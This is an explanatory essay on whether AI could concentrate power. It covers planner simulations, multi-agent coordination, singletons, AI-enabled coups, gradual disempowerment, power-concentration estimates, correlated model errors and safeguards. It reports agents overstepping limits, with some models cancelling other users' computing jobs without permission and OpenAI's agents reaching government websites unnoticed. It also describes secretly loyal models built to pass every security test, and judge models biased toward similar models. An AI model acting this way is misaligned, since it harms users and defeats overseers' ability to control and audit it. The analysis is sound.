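Acemoglu did not conclude that markets alone would keep information dispersed. Large companies were already centralizing it, and he could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same AI model. Although Hayek's followers have often used his essay to oppose regulation, Acemoglu suggested that governments might now need to regulate to preserve the decentralization Hayek valued.

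### A simulated planner with the answers

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a June 2026 computer simulation in which a planner outperformed two kinds of market at supplying an invented economy with 150 sectors. Each was scored on welfare loss, which combines eleven harms, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. Over ten such economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for the ordinary market and 0.268 for a market with stronger protection against shortages. The planner also beat both markets in every one of 100 further economies.

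However, the planner received much of the information that a real one would have to discover. It had the full table of the inputs each sector needs, every sector's capacity, and a slightly noisy version of the hidden local information. Its estimates of demand were off by only about 3 percent on average. The simulated firms did not get the table and did not have to buy inputs from one another.

The markets also started with a large handicap. The program assigned 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, which left 61 sectors without a firm in a typical economy. New firms could not enter, however high prices rose. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78 percent. But the planner had a rule that prioritized essential goods, while the market had nothing comparable, such as emergency reserves or public purchases. The program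 also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner could not lose points for them.

Fernández Salguero describes all these flaws himself and says that the results do not establish the superiority of planning. His simulation does support the narrower claim that computing time is not the main difficulty for sparse tables of this size. It solved the basic production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. A fair test of his other claims would make the planner rely on reports from firms that might hide spare capacity, and would let new firms open wherever there was a shortage.

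### One shared agent or one each

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also doubted that groups of AI agents would coordinate well without a centre, because studies had found that teams of agents often did no better than one strong agent. Those studies mostly gave the whole team a single goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested agents that worked for different people.

They used five AI models and 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared a limited computing budget, programmers needed their fixes approved before a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people ordered food or booked trips together. One shared agent served everybody, or each person had their own agent and the agents could send one another messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved the following results in three of the settings:

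| Setting | One agent per person | One shared agent | Separate agents with new roles or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | better than the shared agent for groups of 4 and 8 |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 95% |

The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to move got a new one. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as for only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

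Some failures happened because no agent took charge, even when one had the necessary information. As groups in the computing setting grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 missed a deadline in these cases, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the case's urgency 80 percent of the time.

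In the group orders, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it. Some models also frequently cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission, though Opus 5 never did.

These results are evidence that a shared agent can improve coordination, but the agent had an advantage similar to the simulated planner's. It received everyone's requests directly, and the scoring assumed people had described their needs honestly. In a real office, a researcher might call every job urgent. The tests also measured what was best for the group, so a user whose job the shared agent dropped might have preferred her own agent.

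Separate agents did much better after fairly simple changes. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to rank the jobs by value. In groups of four and eight, this beat the shared agent even when the leader could only give advice and each person's agent kept control of that person's jobs. The clinic's agents improved when they had firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, though the shared agent might have improved with them too. For the group orders, the most useful change was a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46 percent on a simple retry.

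Much of the benefit of a central system may therefore be available without giving it decision rights. But somebody has to appoint a leader or write the rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that share a resource may have no one to do this. A clinic can set rules for every agent that uses its calendar, but two companies' agents competing for the last cheap seats on a flight have no common manager, and the airline may be happy to let them bid.

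## 2006 to 2026: how likely control by one system or a few owners is

Even a central system that would decide well might never exist, because someone has to gain the power to run it and everyone else has to fail to stop them. The extreme case is Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation.

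The term "singleton" covers far more than the central-system scenario. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic whose voters could dismiss its leaders. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton while staying almost invisible, for example by preventing wars and leaving people to run everything else. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton may therefore hold little information, make few decisions and be accountable to its citizens.

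Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. People have moved from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he expected the trend to continue. Better surveillance and AI could help a single agency stay in control, although cryptography might make strongly centralized control harder. But he set no deadline, so the forecast could still be right if a singleton took a thousand years to form. The trend is also uneven. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

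He saw benefits in a good singleton, such as an end to arms races, but worried that a bad one would lack the usual corrections. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to a country that does better. These corrections all depend on other independent states, which a world with one decision-maker would not have.

### A lead that rivals cannot close

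The quickest way to a singleton is a technological breakthrough that lets one agency stop all the others from catching up. The lead has to be large enough to overcome every rival and last long enough to use, and the leader has to be willing to use it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it did not become a singleton. It had few bombs at first, and it did not use its monopoly to prevent a rival from building one.

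Rocket launches might offer another lead of this kind. Forethought (2026), a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, released a podcast episode on whether SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. The country could then try to lock its rivals out of space, and those rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or by attacking the launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but hold back from using them.

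A lead in AI might grow by itself. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in ability.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would once have made in thirty months. If both companies continue at the faster pace, the rival stays three months behind on the calendar, but that gap is now equivalent to thirty months of progress at the old speed. A smaller lead matters less. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead, equivalent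 to less than ten months of progress in this example.

The gap between the leader and its rivals would shrink if improvements became harder to find, because the leader would reach the hard problems first. Rivals can also hire the leader's staff, steal its models or learn from what it publishes. The leader also still has to turn software into power. It might design a better drone, for example, but someone has to build the drones before they can threaten an army.

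It is unclear whether the speed-up has begun. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true if research needs more and more help to keep the same pace.

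### Coups with an obedient workforce

Taking over one country does not require a lead over the whole world. Today every dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that replaced these people might not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

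The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It describes three dangers:

- Singular loyalty: a head of state or a general openly replaces people with AI systems that obey him alone.
- Secret loyalty: the systems appear to serve the law but work for somebody else.
- Exclusive access: a few officials or company leaders have far better AI than anyone else and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

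Secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. The head of an AI company who had already replaced his staff with obedient systems could tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which would then help design later ones. Without anyone else knowing about the loyalty, an army might eventually buy robots that passed every security test and turned against the government years later.

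*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post about the report of the same name, compares such coups with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. The steps are much the same, except that the AI acts for a small group. The post suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the United States first, or whichever country led in AI, and then use its power against other countries.

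An AI that reliably does what its operators want is safer in one sense, because it doesn't deceive them, but it would also be useful to operators who plan a coup. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that such an AI gives its operators immense power because they need other people less.

Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on what future systems could do. Replacing an army's soldiers with AI systems would take years and be hard to hide, which would give a legislature or the officers time to object. A system's secret loyalty to the plotter would be harder to notice, but the plotter would have to get it past every test. If the army bought from three independent suppliers, compromising one of them might not be enough.

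### A decline that nobody plans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without a plot or a sudden jump in AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
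2. As AI becomes better and cheaper, companies and governments that keep people in these roles lose out to those that replace them.
3. The systems then depend less on people and drift away from what people want.
4. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more.
5. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps cannot even secure what they need to survive.

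Workers have received about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it, so the American economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to do so. Some oil-rich monarchies already collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government, although they spend a lot on them.

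People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people start with all of the economy's income, and the economy then grows tenfold while their total income only doubles. Their share falls to a fifth, and investors have more reason to build power stations for data centres than to build houses. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable.

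The decline could start before AI is ready. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years may decide not to become a radiologist, and a hospital may stop training new ones. With fewer radiologists, the hospital would have to rely on AI sooner.

In this scenario, decisions pass to AI systems and people cannot take them back. But there may be many systems with different owners, and none needs to gather the world's information. The result is closer to Schneider's megasystem problem than to a single global brain.

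In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, described a related scenario in which a few people do end up in charge. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose the major investments and shape what people believe. Hadshar said that such gradual changes deserve attention as well as deliberate seizures of power.

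Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers a smooth decline unlikely. He notes that every reaction in these scenarios makes things worse, whereas real societies also push back. He also argues that people respond to what they expect. Customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could provoke strikes, bans or violent conflict before the AI exists. He calls such a break a social singularity.

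Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection: people might try to protect jobs through the state or public opinion, but companies would be trying to influence both at the same time. Workers and citizens have often forced powerful institutions to change, which supports Jedlička's view, but they could usually withhold something those institutions needed, such as labour, taxes or military service. A strike by 10,000 warehouse workers has much less force once robots can do the work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it. Conflict could also backfire, for example if a government took emergency powers to end it and then kept them.

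### The estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates the likelihood of several routes to control by a few people. It gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

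Anyone unsure that these conditions will hold would put the overall risk from these routes lower. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and that alignment then has a 60 percent chance of success, would multiply the estimate by both figures and get about 11 percent. The estimate covers only what Schneider calls leashed systems, so it also leaves out cases where the AI itself takes control.

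nonplus attributes most of this probability to routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. In one of the two largest, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by company heads alone add up to about 8 percent.

The ranges around these figures are wide. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into parts helps readers see where they disagree, but it does not turn judgements into measurements. An invented example shows how sensitive such a model can be. Suppose a company head who wants to control the future has to clear four hurdles:

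| Hurdle | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a large enough lead | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Tries to take control | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Gets past the home government | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Gets past other states | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All four | 3% | 8% | 16% |

Nobody could say with much confidence whether the true chance of clearing any one hurdle was 40 or 50 percent. Yet raising all four middle guesses by ten percentage points doubles the result from 8 to 16 percent, and lowering them all by ten points cuts it to 3 percent.

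Other forecasts differ even more. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance of stable autocracy above 50 percent and uses a simulation to argue that it can be prevented only until around 2027. Bostrom also thought a singleton more likely than not. These forecasts don't directly contradict one another, because an autocracy may have thousands of powerful officials and a singleton may be democratic. According to *New 80k problem profile*, researchers also disagree about how few people would end up in control, whether they would take control deliberately, and whether company heads or heads of state are the greater danger.

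nonplus gives company heads a fairly low figure mainly because their own governments would probably notice a company gaining that much power and could act against it. Governments do have courts, police and armies. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk showed that a government can also put serious pressure on a company without using force.

But a government can't always see what a company is doing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC, the financial regulator, in the middle of the year, and the company had not noticed, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). If a company can miss what its own agents do, government officials may miss more. A company could also keep its best model for internal use.

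The government may not want to stop the company either. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and Donald Trump signed it too. Görgen reports that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The government keeps any power it already had, but the commitment suggests it is not eager to use it.

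Governments' dependence on a company's AI could further weaken their check on that company. Cotra describes a future in which police and armies rely on the leading company's AI to defend them against everyone else's. A defence minister could still order the company to obey, but the company might be the only one able to protect the ministry's computers. A company that governments can stop in 2026 might therefore be much harder to stop later. If the president and the company are allies, as in one of nonplus's two largest routes, there is no such check from the start.

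### Rivals, states and regulators

Power is far from concentrated in one place today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies. But income is at best a rough guide to power, which *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, even over the resistance of others. A company with 1 percent of the world's income could have enormous power if no hospital or bank could work without it.

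Competition between AI companies is the most direct evidence against a single system. Besides the three American developers that Cotra describes as months apart, Meta and several Chinese companies make capable models. ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, had less than half of the market by mid-2026, and people who dislike its advice can quickly ask Gemini or Claude instead.

Several companies may still have very few people in charge. Tech Policy Press' *concentration of power in the broligarch era* reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60 percent of the votes at Meta, and that Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold more than half of those at Alphabet. If four people could make the final decisions at each of five companies, the total of twenty would be within nonplus's limit of 25. But they would have to work together and keep their governments from stopping them. Rivalry makes this harder, since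 any of them could gain by exposing the others.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another kind of protection, because the maker can't withdraw a downloaded copy, read what its users write or change its answers. The best ones are Chinese and were some months behind the leading models in late 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report in which two Republican committee chairmen in the US House named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using these Chinese models. But running a large open-weight model still takes expensive chips, and a lag of some months would matter much more if AI research sped up tenfold.

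The delay may also depend on whether the leaders sell access to their best models, because rivals can train weaker models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American company that stopped selling access to its best model would fall behind commercially but might widen its technical lead.

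China has its own companies, chips and army, so no American company or president could control the world without overcoming it. This rivalry makes a singleton less likely, but American AI systems do little to make people in Xinjiang freer. Rivalry can also speed up the concentration of power within each country, because leaders can present central control as necessary for winning.

Regulators have gained some powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI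 as soon as that month. In Kun's terms, the Commission is a forum that can ask questions and impose sanctions. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could treat the maximum fine of €1.5 billion as a business expense, but it could not ignore the loss of the European market.

AI may also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects cheap AI to let voters check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which used to take time and expertise. This would help most where people can choose among several assistants and are free to publish what they find. Page also describes a bad scenario resembling George Orwell's *1984*.

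In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to doubt a sudden takeover. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital has to change its contracts, retrain its staff and decide who is liable before it can let a new model assign beds. Each delay gives competitors time to catch up and lawmakers time to respond. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, and they want societies to become more resilient.

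This is a strong argument against any route that needs millions of organizations to hand over their decisions within a year or two. Slow adoption would also slow gradual disempowerment, but might not stop it. The argument is weaker against a route in which a company uses its best model only in its own laboratory, because nobody else has to adopt anything. An army that believes its enemy is about to deploy autonomous weapons may also change faster than a hospital.

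### Many suppliers with one answer

Competition protects people's choices less if all the competitors give the same advice. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models open-ended requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers from each. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across the requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a measure where identical texts score 1.

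Part of that similarity is unavoidable, since any two answers about time will share some vocabulary, however original they are. The two groups of metaphors are easier to interpret. A teacher who sends one pupil to ChatGPT and another to a Chinese model, hoping for different poems, may get two poems that compare time to a river.

Language models also share errors, which is more serious than sharing metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. People would probably also match more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most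 accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

Suppose a good applicant seeks work at five companies, each of which uses a different model to screen applications and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good candidates. If the errors are independent, all five reject her about 3 times in 10,000. If half of each model's errors come from a weakness that all five share, such as a tendency to mark down gaps in employment, all five reject her about one time in ten. Each company's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference.

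This similarity has some of the effects of a central system, although nobody controls all the software. Nobody has decided to exclude the applicant from every job, and she cannot appeal to anyone about the pattern. But no owner can use the shared weakness to favour his friends, and each company can change its own software. Similarity is therefore much more a reason to worry about lost variety than about control by a few people. The models in both studies are also old by late-2026 standards, and developers could train later ones to differ more.

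The companies also share suppliers, which do give some people control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers buy. Nvidia's revenue for one quarter reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63 percent of the market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's service disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity.

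A cloud company can also cut off a customer. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler was offline for about a month. A chip maker or cloud company can therefore have great power over AI systems without knowing what anybody asks them. Ten competing assistants in the same data centres would be less independent than they appear, because the data centres' owner could cut off all ten. Google's own AI chips make it somewhat less dependent on Nvidia, though TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both companies.

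### Safeguards and their costs

An independent audit addresses the claim that nobody outside can inspect or overrule the system. The auditor needs access to the model and its records, and somebody must be able to stop the model's use if the audit finds serious problems. Without that power, an audit lets outsiders inspect the system but not overrule it. Davidson and colleagues want audits to look for secret loyalties in particular. But audits delay useful products, and every auditor with full access is another person who might leak a valuable or dangerous model.

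Auditors will probably need AI to examine systems this complicated, and that AI may miss errors it shares with the system it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. An auditor could use several dissimilar models and have people check a sample of the results, but this would cost more and take longer.

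Keeping data in separate systems would prevent one AI system from taking it all in. A government could store tax, health and police records separately and let an outside program ask only narrow questions, such as whether a person is over 65. But some useful patterns would then go unseen. A model that could read every clinic's records might detect that a common drug was harming people who also took another one. Separation also does little to limit a company whose billion users give it information voluntarily.

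Interoperability means that competing services can exchange data, so users can switch without starting again. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires WhatsApp to let other messaging services connect to it. If a person could move her conversations and preferences from one AI assistant to another, a rival could combine her information just as well, and her decisions would be less likely to keep passing through the same system. But every transfer creates an opportunity for theft or fraud, and making data easy to move conflicts with rules that keep it separate. Requiring the person's consent to each transfer would reduce this conflict if she had time to read the terms.

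Cotra's proposal goes further by requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that none of them could secretly become far better than everyone else at combining information. Criminals could then buy access too and use the model to find weaknesses in software. She prefers this requirement to forcing companies to stay level with one another, because a closer race leaves them less time to make their systems safe.

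Limits on delegated decisions would keep some choices from passing through the system. A law could require a person to decide whether to imprison someone, remove a voter from the rolls or launch a weapon. If officials decide 100,000 cases a year and are right 90 percent of the time, while a program would be right 95 percent of the time, the rule causes 5,000 extra mistakes a year. Lawmakers could reduce that number by applying the rule only to irreversible decisions. They would also have to give officials enough time and staff to disagree with the program, or the officials would do little more than sign off on its decisions.

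Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Hadshar would also give several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a court or legislature could examine what the executive does with its own. This makes the executive easier to overrule, but the government has to pay for systems that partly duplicate one another, and secrets can leak from more places.

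Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Such a model would refuse to help with an illegal coup, but it would offer no protection where the ruler writes the law. None of these safeguards binds an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. Democracies can try to slow such a rival by restricting exports of advanced chips, but that costs their own companies sales and gives the rival a stronger reason to make its own chips.
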